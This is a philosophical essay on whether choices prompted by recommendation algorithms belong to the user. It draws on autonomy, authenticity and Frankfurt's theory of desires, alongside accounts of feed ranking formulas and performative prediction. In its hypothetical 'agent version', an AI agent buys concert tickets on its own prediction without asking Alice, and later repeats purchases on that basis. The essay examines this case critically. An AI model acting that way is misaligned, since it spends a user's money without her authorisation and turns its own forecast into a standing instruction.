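# Whether choices prompted by recommendation algorithms are still the user's own

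## What it means for a choice to be one's own

Recommender systems are programs that select and order what a person sees on a website or app, mostly by predicting how that person will react. They arrange social media feeds, choose the next song or video, and place adverts. They base their predictions on behavioural signals, which are recorded acts, such as clicks, pauses and purchases, used as evidence of what someone wants. Because what people see affects what they do, these systems also help to produce the behaviour they predict. Whether the resulting choices still belong to the people who make them is a question about self-government, which philosophers debated long before recommender systems existed. Their favourite examples of losing self-government are brainwashing and addiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). They still disagree about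 what distinguishes those influences from the ordinary ones that lie behind everything anyone does.

### Alice's two tickets

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) gives a fictional case. One evening Alice opens Sharely, a social network, and scrolls past many photos of friends at parties and clubs. The photos make her unhappy that she has spent all her free evenings at home lately. Then she sees an advert for a concert ticket seller, follows the link, and finds a concert the next weekend by a band she knows slightly and mildly enjoys. She invites her friend Brandon, and when he agrees to come, she buys two tickets.

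Sharely's algorithm set the order of the posts. In training, it is rewarded for the time users spend on the site and the adverts they click. It has learnt that people with profiles like Alice's tend to click on adverts for late-night events after seeing friends at such events, especially in the evening. Graff worries that Alice's decision "may no longer really be her own".

Call this the advert version: the feed shows the advert, and Alice decides. The same two tickets could reach her account in other ways.

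In the one-tap version, Sharely already has her card details, and the advert includes a button that buys two tickets immediately. She taps it before she has considered the band, the date or Brandon. Video autoplay has the same effect. The next clip starts unless the viewer stops it, so someone can watch for an hour without ever deciding to.

In the agent version, Alice uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for her over several steps with limited supervision. She sees no advert. The agent predicts that she would buy the tickets, so it buys them without asking, and she finds out from the receipt. The idea predates this technology. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) discussed "predictive shopping", which large data sets about people's previous choices were making feasible, and found that most people (though not all) reject it and prefer to choose for themselves.

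### Agency

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and also the exercise of that capacity. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The person has a goal and some idea of how to reach it, and acts on both. Alice clearly does this in the advert version. She wants a night out, believes the tickets will get her one, and buys them. Her purchase is no less intentional even if the feed made her want the night out.

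The one-tap version, in which touching an advert buys the tickets, is harder. If someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar, Anscombe and Davidson treat this as one event under two descriptions, intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". Because it is intentional under at least one description, it counts as something the person did. Similarly, if Alice touched the advert only to see who was playing, she did buy two tickets, but unintentionally. By contrast, a clip that starts by itself while she looks out of the window is not her action under any description.

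In the agent version, Alice does nothing at the moment of purchase, so the purchase is an exercise of her agency only if an earlier act of hers, such as setting up the agent, somehow makes it one. The software may well have agency in a thinner sense. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Railton, 2026) uses a definition broad enough to include machines, on which agency is the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. A program that buys concert tickets meets that definition, but it doesn't follow that Alice chose anything.

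The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that an account of intentional action explains what it is to do something on purpose, but need not explain more demanding kinds of action, such as autonomous or wholehearted action. He also distinguishes taking part defectively in one's own action from not taking part at all. Alice's part in the advert version is at worst defective, while in the agent version she has no part at the moment that counts.

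### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own choices by standards one accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), philosophers usually require two things. The person must be competent, which includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. The desires that move her must also in some sense be her own, which many accounts take to mean that she can reflect on them and endorse them. Autonomy therefore differs from simply being able to act without constraint. A user who is free to close an app may still be acting on a desire that is not her own.

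A person can therefore have agency without autonomy, as the advert version of Alice's case shows. She buys the tickets on purpose, for a reason she could state, but her dissatisfaction grew out of photos that the algorithm had placed where they were likely to lead to a click. Graff then supposes that Alice had earlier decided to spend some of her evenings learning French. In that case, a passing mood has overridden a plan she made for herself, and once the mood fades she may wonder why she bought the tickets.

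*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) defines autonomy as liberty, or independence from controlling influences, plus agency, the capacity for intentional action. Varshney argues that recommender systems take away liberty by controlling users, and often agency too, since users rarely give informed consent and mostly face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The claim about agency seems too strong in Alice's case, because she bought the tickets intentionally even if she never had a real chance to refuse Sharely's terms. If her autonomy has suffered, it is because of how the recommendation influenced her.

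*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) separates the capacity for self-determination from its exercise, and recalls Kant's strict standard for the exercise. For Kant, a person who acts on whims without caring whether she ought to is living heteronomously, under the rule of something other than herself. Alice probably fails that test, as does anyone who sees a poster on the way home and buys a ticket on impulse, so the test doesn't help much in finding out what is special about the feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows a more reasonable standard by separating basic autonomy, which most adults must have on any plausible account, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches.

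Graff treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as primarily a property of a whole life. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Graff describes the autonomous person as part author of her own life. A single act is autonomous when it contributes to such a life, which depends on whether the person can act for good reasons and whether those reasons fit her wider commitments. One concert hardly matters on this view, but if the feed redirects Alice every evening she logs in and she never learns French, she is no longer the author of a large part of her life.

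Being influenced does not by itself stop a choice from being one's own. Graff also imagines the evening without the advert, where Alice has scrolled through the same photos and feels the same insecurity, and Brandon happens to message her about the concert. Her decision may be just as poor. But Brandon knew nothing of her mood and would have written anyway, whereas the feed looks as it does because feeds like it get clicks. It is hard to say whether that difference affects Alice's ownership of the choice or only what one should think of the influencer, because her state of mind could be identical in both cases.

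### Authenticity

A person acts authentically when her motives are her own and also express who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) begins with a puzzle in ordinary speech. Everything a person does is her own in the sense that she is the one doing it, yet people sometimes say that something they did wasn't really them, and they seem to mean something by it.

A choice can be autonomous without being authentic. Suppose Alice thinks carefully, concludes that French is the better use of her time, and stays in with a grammar book for a year, although she has always been happiest in a crowd near a stage. She governs her choices, but they reflect little of who she is. The reverse can happen in the one-tap version. If Alice has loved live music all her life, buying the tickets suits her very well, even though she never considered the purchase and so did not govern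 it.

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, splits authenticity into two parts that can vary separately. The first is volitional alignment, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A person has it when the desire she acts on matches the desire she wants to act on. The second is self-understanding, which means knowing one's deeper desires, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose the profession to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She goes to work every day and does her job intentionally and competently, but she lacks volitional alignment. She also lacks self-understanding until she sees that the conflict comes from her parents' wishes.

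Some philosophers doubt that Alice has a true self for her acts to express. Richard Rorty thought it a myth that people discover an existing truth about themselves. Brown concedes that people partly make themselves, but replies that they still need to know what suits them as they do so. That seems right, and it means authenticity can help us judge whether a choice is one's own, even without a theory of the true self.

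### Endorsing a behaviour and accepting a prediction

Philosophers often say that a choice is one's own if one "identifies with" the desire behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy explains, this can mean either acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, without judging it, or approving of it. Brown's two parts point to this distinction, which is easy to miss when software describes people to themselves.

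Alice endorses her behaviour if she stands behind the desire that led her to buy. She accepts the prediction if she believes Sharely's picture of her is true. She can do either without the other. If she says, "Yes, I buy things when I feel left out, and I wish I didn't", she accepts the prediction but doesn't endorse her behaviour. If she says, "I'm delighted about this concert, but I'm not some lonely person who envies her friends", she endorses her behaviour but rejects the prediction.

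Graff describes a variation in which a description of Alice and her own decision nearly merge. Sharely shows Alice a message saying that her activity indicates an interest in spending her evenings more actively, and on reflection she decides that she would like to. This decision is a separate step, since she could have agreed with the message as a description of her without deciding anything. But the message made the step easy by presenting a guess about her behaviour as a statement about what she wants.

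A recommender system's profile of a person may also be quite unlike her own description of herself. Cadelo (2026) contrasts these profiles with the stories people use to give meaning to the events of their lives. A profile could predict very well which tickets Alice will buy but contain nothing about why a concert matters to her.

Neither attitude settles whether the choice was hers. People can acknowledge an addiction as part of themselves and still be in its grip. People also have traits they never fully approve of that are still authentically theirs, and others rightly hold them responsible for those traits.

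### Four checks

For a given act, four questions separate the issues.

- What triggered it: did Alice go looking for a concert, or did a system derive the prompt from her past behaviour?
- Does she endorse it, in the sense of standing behind the desire she acted on?
- Did she act for reasons of her own, which she could recognise as reasons and which fit the rest of what she cares about?
- Did the system produce the endorsement, so that her approval is itself a result of what the feed showed her?

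The questions come from competing theories, so a choice can count as one's own under one theory but not another. Some theories consider only whether a motive fits the person's own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy, a strict theory of this kind implies that an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself, regardless of how she came to have no objection. Other theories require that she be able to respond to reasons, or that her reasoning be free of outside control. Alice could be glad of her tickets, and so satisfy the first kind of theory, without meeting the requirements of the others.

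### What depends on the answer

The most familiar reason it matters whether a choice is one's own is responsibility. On some views, autonomy goes together with moral and legal responsibility and also protects people from interference for their own good. If the purchase was Alice's own, she should bear the cost, and nobody should cancel the order to protect her from herself. In the agent version, it is more natural to hold responsible whoever designed the agent or set it running. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems are not moral agents and have no duties, so the duties fall on designers, users and other responsible people. Alice and the company can also both be responsible. Graff compares a platform to someone who exposes others to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can show that it made a particular person ill. Sharely's owner could be at fault for how it runs the feed while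 Alice still owes the money for her tickets.

The answer also affects what a system may learn from the act. All three versions could produce the same sales record of two tickets on Alice's account. In the advert version, the record is some evidence of what she wants, though perhaps only of what she wants when she feels left out. In the one-tap version, it may reflect only where the button was. In the agent version, it adds no information about Alice's wishes, because the agent bought the tickets based on its own prediction. Training software on that record would mean counting the prediction as evidence for itself. Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate what users want on reflection because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals.

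It is also unclear whether one act can authorise others. According to the entry on personal autonomy, a person who claims control over some part of her life is claiming that any power over it is illegitimate unless she authorises it. But authorisation can be hollow. A president whose army dictates which laws to approve still signs them, and tapping a button may be similar. Suppose the agent buys tickets again next month on the ground that Alice goes to concerts. If she chose the first concert herself, the second purchase has some basis in her own choice, although one evening out is weak grounds for a standing instruction. If she bought the first tickets by accident, or the agent bought them on its own, the second purchase rests on a decision Alice never made. Even if she kept the first tickets and enjoyed the concert, it would be unclear whether that gave the agent permission to buy the next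 pair.

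## How past behaviour becomes a prompt to act

Alice opened Sharely with no plan to go to a concert, but bought two tickets that evening. In between, software chose what she saw, based mostly on records of what she and other people had done before. An implicit trigger is a prompt that a system derives from past behaviour without the person asking for it. If Alice had typed "concerts next weekend" into a search box, the trigger would have been her own, although software would still have chosen which concerts appeared first.

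### From millions of posts to one screen

Platforms keep many details of their recommendation systems secret, but the systems have a lot in common. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual four-stage design, pieced together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

1. Moderation: automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower ranking later.
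2. Candidate generation: a fast, rough method cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that might interest this user. On networks built around following, these are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows.
3. Ranking: a more expensive model gives each candidate a score, and the system sorts them by score.
4. Re-ranking: the system adjusts the list as a whole, for example by separating posts from the same author.

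Alice chose to follow the friends whose party photos she saw, so she had some influence over the second stage, but none over which photos came first. The advert probably reached her differently, since on most platforms a separate recommender picks the adverts, which the platform then places between posts. Graff's Sharely, however, trains one algorithm for both jobs. With separate systems, a concert advert could also follow gloomy scrolling by coincidence.

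### Scoring two posts

In the ranking stage, models trained on past engagement estimate how likely Alice is to like, comment on or share a post if she sees it. A formula combines the estimates into one score. Brown reproduces a simplified example from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

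Pr means probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the post. The first four terms predict what Alice will do. The other three estimate what sort of post it is and lower the ranking of posts the platform would rather not promote.

Suppose either a friend's party photo or a short French lesson could appear at the top of Alice's feed. The estimates in this table are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

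| Term | Weight | Party photo: estimate | Party photo: points | French lesson: estimate | French lesson: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
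| Total | | | 1.45 | | 1.20 |

The photo ranks first, although Alice is more likely to like and share the lesson, because she is predicted to look at the photo for eighteen seconds and the lesson for six. If an engineer halves the weight on dwell time, the photo's score falls to 0.85 and the lesson's to 1.00, so the lesson ranks first even though Alice's behaviour hasn't changed.

Some platforms choose these weights by hand, and others use an algorithm to find the weights that best serve a single goal, such as keeping users on the platform. Platforms also change the weights when the interface changes because, as Thorburn and colleagues point out, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, so each like means less.

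TikTok's formula seems to have the same form. *Beyond possessive agency* (Mbioh, 2025) discusses a simplified version, obtained by the New York Times, that adds up weighted predictions of likes, comments, playing time and whether the user will play the video at all. The signals behind such predictions include deliberate acts, such as subscribing to a channel, and many that people hardly notice, such as replaying a few seconds, hovering over a thumbnail or scrolling at a certain speed.

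### What has changed in current feeds

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. The version that X (2026) released in May uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) adapted from the company's Grok model. The transformer uses a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to estimate the probability of fifteen different reactions to each candidate post. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so its engineers no longer specify which facts about a post or a user are relevant.

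The last step is still a weighted sum, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author. The biggest difference from the 2022 description is the model that makes the predictions. The order of the stages also differs slightly, because X's filter for spam and violent content runs after the ranking.

The weights keep changing. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Antipov (2026) notes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. If Alice copies the link to a party photo to complain about it to Brandon, the system records a very strong sign of interest.

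X also added a page where users can download data on how the ranking system has treated their posts and account. Pensler explains in *Auf GitHub* that the page is open only to people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. Someone like Alice, who mainly scrolls, might not qualify.

Other companies now find candidates with generative recommendation. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) explains that each item has a semantic ID, a short code that reflects its content, so similar items tend to have similar codes. A model then generates the code of the item to show next, much as a language model generates the next word. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a system of this kind, built on a pretrained language model, that Snapchat has launched for short videos.

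Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, goes further by using predicted interests to guide AI agents that make new videos. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes this advertising system, which serves more than 400 million users. The system adds the videos to a growing pool and picks from it when a user arrives. On a platform like that, Alice's concert advert might not have existed until a model predicted that people like her would respond to it.

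### Other people's behaviour

The forecast is based only partly on Alice's own record. Brown, following the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that most social media recommenders predict a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Users can count as similar because of their age, location, language or contacts, but past behaviour matters most.

Brown compares this grouping to the way an insurer sets a young driver's premium from the accidents of other young drivers. The insurer uses categories that people recognise, whereas a recommender might group Alice with people who recently bought a novelty sweater, if that predicts clicks. In 2018 Black users of Netflix reported that its suggestions seemed tailored to their race. Brown regards this as an unintended by-product of a system that uses whatever patterns predict engagement.

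*Artificial intelligence and identity* (Bjerring and Busch, 2024) uses the term "statistical individual" for a person as such a system represents them. The system treats the person as a point in a space with many dimensions, finds the group of people near that point, and infers that the person probably shares the group's other properties. The inputs can seem odd to the person they describe. A Danish system, no longer in use, estimated people's risk of long-term unemployment from about fifty inputs, including the longitude of their home.

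When X's transformer ranks posts for Alice, it takes her history as input, but it also relies on other users' records, from which it learnt what usually follows such a history.

Some of what a user sees may have little to do with her or with people like her. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a test with 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with the chronological feed, the "For You" feed showed more right-leaning content to accounts of every political type, which looks more like a general tilt than personalisation. But the algorithm amplified toxic content by 80% for left-leaning accounts and had no significant effect on it for right-leaning ones.

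### What a twelve-second view shows

Even the part of the forecast that does come from Alice's behaviour is hard to interpret. Brown imagines someone who scrolls past video *x* and then stops for twelve seconds at video *y*. A recommender will probably respond with more videos like *y*, but at least six explanations fit the record:

- The person enjoys videos like *y* and wants more of them.
- *Y* was eye-catching, and the person has no preference between the two kinds.
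- *Y* was eye-catching, but the person thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather have more like *x*.
- *Y* was eye-catching, but the person thinks both kinds are a waste of time and would rather have something else, *z*.
- The person wasn't watching, because their spouse had started talking to them.
- The person hated the video, watched it anyway, and wants no more like it.

This problem is older than recommender systems. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen criticised other economists for inferring people's preferences from their choices. His *Rational Fools* (1977) argues that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even though another option would leave them better off. An observer who sees only the choice can't distinguish this from self-interest. Brown adds the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a reward or feeling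 ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that we also need other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

One reply is that platforms have thousands of observations of each user. That helps with accidents like the talking spouse, which should average out over time. It doesn't help if the error always goes in the same direction. If eye-catching videos reliably stop someone who thinks they are a waste of time, more data will only make the system more confident that she will stop again. (Some researchers therefore model users as having an impulsive system and a reflective one.)

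Users can also correct the record by marking what they don't want. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave negative feedback a high weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it let people improve their feeds. But marking posts takes effort, and a user who never presses "not interested" may not have bothered.

Someone who enjoys a kind of video and someone who can't look away from it will both stop scrolling, and the system can predict both correctly without distinguishing between them. This ambiguity may not matter much for forecasting alone, but it does matter if anyone takes the forecast as evidence of what the person wants.

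### Foreseeing a choice without touching it

So far, the trigger has involved both a prediction and an act based on it, but someone can make a prediction without acting on it. Suppose Brandon knows Alice well enough to be sure that she'll say yes to a concert this weekend, and he keeps this to himself. Someone else invites her, and she says yes. Brandon was right, but his prediction had no effect on her, and it would be strange to say that the choice was less her own because he had predicted it.

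In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible for it as he would have been if Black had not existed.

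Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, but his point applies fairly well to ownership. Suppose Sharely has a concert advert ready and will show it to Alice only if she seems unlikely to buy a ticket. That evening she looks up the band because she heard one of its songs at work, and buys two tickets. Sharely never shows the advert, so it played no part in what she did, even if it would certainly have worked.

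A well-known objection from the philosophers David Widerker and Robert Kane concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's choices are determined in advance, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not accept that Jones is responsible. If the sign is not a guarantee, Jones could still have decided otherwise, so the action was avoidable. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's claim about unavoidable acts. It matters less for Alice, since recommenders estimate probabilities and nobody claims that her purchase was inevitable. Her case depends only on the more modest point that an influence which never operates does not explain what someone did.

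### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In a real feed, a recommender makes a prediction and then acts on it by putting one post above another. This is a form of steering, which means changing what a person does by choosing what they see.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a mathematical account of the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome that it is about. A traffic forecast, for example, can send drivers onto other roads. In ordinary machine learning, a model learns from data that come from a fixed source. Here the source depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, then the model's expected error is

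PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on a single case z. The settings appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the behaviour that the predictions have to match.

Engineers usually deal with changes in users' behaviour by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the error function meets certain mathematical conditions and people's behaviour shifts only mildly in response to the model, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits the data its own use produces. Another model might still do better, because it could lead people to behave differently and predict that behaviour more accurately.

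Suppose Sharely's model predicts that people like Alice click on concert adverts after seeing party photos. The feed shows them this combination more often, they click, and the new data confirm the prediction. If the feed hardly ever shows them French lessons, the model learns very little about how they would have responded. The model's predictions are accurate, but they are about how people behave while using this particular feed.

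### Separating the two with a randomised comparison

A ranking score estimates what Alice will do if she sees a post, not what she would have done otherwise, so an advert can score highly without changing what she does. An experiment can measure the difference that showing the advert makes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have profiles like Alice's and 5,000 of them, chosen at random, see the concert advert. Of those who see it, 250 (5%) buy tickets, compared with 100 (2%) of the rest. A model that forecast 5% for people who see the advert was right, but the advert accounts for only about 150 of the 250 purchases. If it put nobody off, the other 100 or so buyers would have bought tickets anyway.

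Platforms constantly run randomised comparisons, called A/B tests. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) found that when TikTok added a new way of finding candidates to recommend in one category of content, engagement with that category rose by about 4.1%, but overall engagement rose by only 0.011%. If both figures count the same kind of engagement, and the category makes up more than about 0.6% of the total, then most of the category's gain must have come at the expense of other content. The change would then have mainly redirected what people were already doing. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that an improved advertising recommender raised revenue by 3.07% at Kuaishou.

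Both tests show that changing a recommender changes what happens on the platform. But they compare one recommender with another, so they can't measure how people would behave without one. It isn't obvious what having no recommender would mean, since any feed has to put something first. A chronological feed is a reasonable comparison, but it also steers people towards whoever posted last.

A randomised comparison also measures an average effect, which reveals little about any one person. In the invented example, the results don't show whether Alice is one of the 150 people who bought tickets because of the advert or one of the 100 who would have bought them anyway. Other evidence might help, such as whether she had looked up the band earlier that week. If the advert did lead her to buy, it may have played on her mood, or she may simply have learned from it that a band she likes was coming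 to town.

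## Checking whether the person endorses the choice

Suppose the advert did cause Alice's purchase, and she would have stayed at home without it. On one influential theory, the choice can still be hers, because that depends on her attitude to the desire that moved her. Harry Frankfurt set out this theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982) alongside "Free Agency" (1975), his own criticism of it.

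### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy a ticket. Alice has many of these at once and doesn't act on most of them. Her will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Alice has one if she wants to want to study French.

Some second-order desires have no bearing on how a person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug to learn what the craving is like, but has no wish to take it. If the doctor also wanted the craving to lead to action, that would be a second-order volition, a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's theory is based on these volitions. They don't have to be moral or wise, and he allows that people may form them on a whim.

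Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but no second-order volitions. Animals and small children are wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Adults can also act wantonly, some more often than others.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt's 1971 essay describes three people with the same addiction, each of whom will inevitably take the drug.

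The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he would prefer to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that the force that moved him was not his own, even though the craving was literally his. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade.

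Frankfurt says that the willing addict's will is not free, because his craving would make him take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But in Frankfurt's view the addict still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", and may be morally responsible for taking it.

This goes further than the case of Black and Jones, because Black never did anything, whereas the addiction acts on the man the whole time. He would have taken the drug even if he had hated it. If Frankfurt is right, a recommender could both guarantee and cause a person's reaction, and the reaction might still be the person's own.

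Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's desire moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and that either would be enough. If Frankfurt is right, the addict isn't merely approving of something that happens to him, even though the craving would be enough by itself. This is hard to verify in a real case, but what he would do if the craving faded is some evidence. We can ask the same about Alice. If her wish for a night out had gone by the next morning, would she have tried to get it back, perhaps by playing the band's songs?

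Frankfurt also considers an addict whom somebody else has deliberately made into one. He thinks both people may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, although neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. By this reasoning, Sharely's share of the responsibility does not reduce Alice's. (Whether it matters that someone else produced her approval, and not only her desire, is a separate problem.)

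### Alice approves, regrets or has no view

Suppose first that Alice approves. She notices that the photos have put her in the mood to go out, and she is glad that something did. On Frankfurt's theory the purchase is her own, even though the feed triggered it, as long as she endorses the desire that led to it. Being pleased with the tickets is not enough. She might endorse wanting to hear the band with Brandon but dislike wanting to spend money to stop feeling left out. Whether the purchase is hers then depends on which desire moved her to buy the tickets, and she may not know which one did.

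Suppose that Alice has regrets while she is buying. She wants to act on her desire to study French, but she acts on her desire to buy instead. Her desires are arranged like the unwilling addict's, with the large difference that she could have closed the app. Watson concedes that a clash between what people want and what they think best does not by itself distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. So the purchase might not express anything Alice endorses and still be entirely her fault.

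She might also have no view, which is likely in the one-tap version, where she tapped the button without considering whether she wanted that impulse to move her. Alice is not a wanton in general, since she cares about being someone who learns French, but she behaved like one in this act. Much of what people do on a feed is probably like this, which is a problem for a theory that makes endorsement the mark of a person's own acts.

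### Why a higher desire should count as hers

Watson objects that a second-order volition is simply another desire. Alice wants to go out, but she also wants not to be the kind of person who goes to a concert because she saw party photos. The second desire also competes with the first, and it is unclear why it should be more truly hers. She could even be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them prevails. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the matter, the same problem arises for that desire, and so on without end.

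Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He replied that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question arises. Watson found this unhelpful because either the person arbitrarily refuses to ask further questions, or what matters is the decisive commitment rather than the hierarchy of desires. Frankfurt largely conceded the point. Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later called the idea of decisive commitment "terribly obscure".

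Higher desires can also be the wrong ones to act on. One exercise in Pomona College's course notes on the essay is to look for someone who would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on a second-order one. An example may be a woman who grew up believing that dancing is sinful and wishes she didn't want to dance, but goes dancing anyway. She got the higher desire from her parents, and it isn't obviously more her own than a desire she picked up from a feed.

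Watson replaces the levels with a distinction between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her values determine what she does.

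On this view, Alice starts by asking whether the concert is worth her Saturday night, not which of her desires to act on. If she decides it is, she will usually also want to act on her desire to go, but that second-order desire follows from her judgement about the concert.

Watson can also deal with the dancer. He says that people often keep attitudes from their upbringing that they no longer accept, such as guilt about divorce in someone who sees no reason to stay married. He counts these attitudes as mere desires, even though they may sound like values. He also doesn't treat values and appetites as opposed. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think it a loss to live on tasteless capsules. Similarly, Alice may value nights out partly because she sometimes craves them, so a feed that arouses the craving isn't necessarily working against her values.

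Watson argues that values end the regress because people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep, and anyone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left. This is a better way to end the regress than a decisive commitment. But Watson's answer assumes that people have fairly articulate values, and he admits that a coherent life plan is for most people "something of a fiction". He also acknowledges that his theory has as much trouble as Frankfurt's with attitudes that brainwashing has produced.

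### Wholeheartedness and standing policies

Frankfurt later argued that endorsing a desire does not require adding anything to it. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a person as wholehearted when she does what she wants, the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and no higher desire conflicts with it. The regress stops because what matters is the absence of conflict. She need not be enthusiastic, since Frankfurt says people can consent to their desires "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation".

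This standard is very easy to meet because it allows for resignation. If Alice spent a year trying to scroll less, gave up, and no longer minds, she now counts as wholehearted, provided she really consents to being someone who scrolls. That implies she became free by giving up, which is hard to believe. Peeters argues that Frankfurt's later replies end the regress but do not provide sufficient grounds for being a person, which is what the 1971 theory set out to explain.

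The philosopher Michael Bratman looks for the answer in plans. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies that organise what they do over time, and see themselves as agents who persist through long projects. Some of these policies are about how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. Bratman calls these self-governing policies. Alice has one if she has settled that feeling left out is no reason to spend money.

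A review of Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* explains why he thinks such a policy has more authority than another desire would. He draws on a tradition, going back to John Locke, in which being the same person over time consists in psychological connections between one's earlier and later selves. An intention makes such a connection because it refers forward to the same person who will carry it out, which a craving doesn't do. Bratman therefore thinks that Alice herself is in control when her policies control her desires.

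This account fits someone who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. It also covers commitments that go beyond a person's judgement of what is best, which Watson's theory handles less easily. For example, Alice may be committed to learning French without believing it is a better language to learn than Spanish.

The reviewer doubts that these policies can do everything Bratman wants. Bratman thinks a policy of giving no weight to one's desire for revenge also rules out reasoning that starts from "revenge is a justifying consideration" and never mentions the desire. The reviewer replies that this is a different consideration, so it is unclear why the policy should cover it. Similarly, Alice could faithfully ignore the fact that she feels left out and still reason that a night out would do her good, even though the photos put that thought in her head.

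### Habits that nobody has endorsed

An act can be a person's own even if she has never actually endorsed the desire behind it. Alice makes tea when she gets home, sits in the same part of the bus every morning, and greets Brandon with the same joke. She has never asked herself whether she wants the desires behind these habits to move her, but it would be absurd to say that the acts aren't hers.

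The theories can partly account for habits. Frankfurt points out in his 1971 essay that some people are kind whenever they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. That helps only with people who have the higher desire. In his later lectures, he describes identifying with one's desires as "the default condition", which comes about so easily that people rarely notice it. The exceptions include obsessional thoughts and sudden reckless impulses, which he compares to tics and twitches. Bratman similarly holds that people who can step back and reflect don't have to do so every time they act autonomously.

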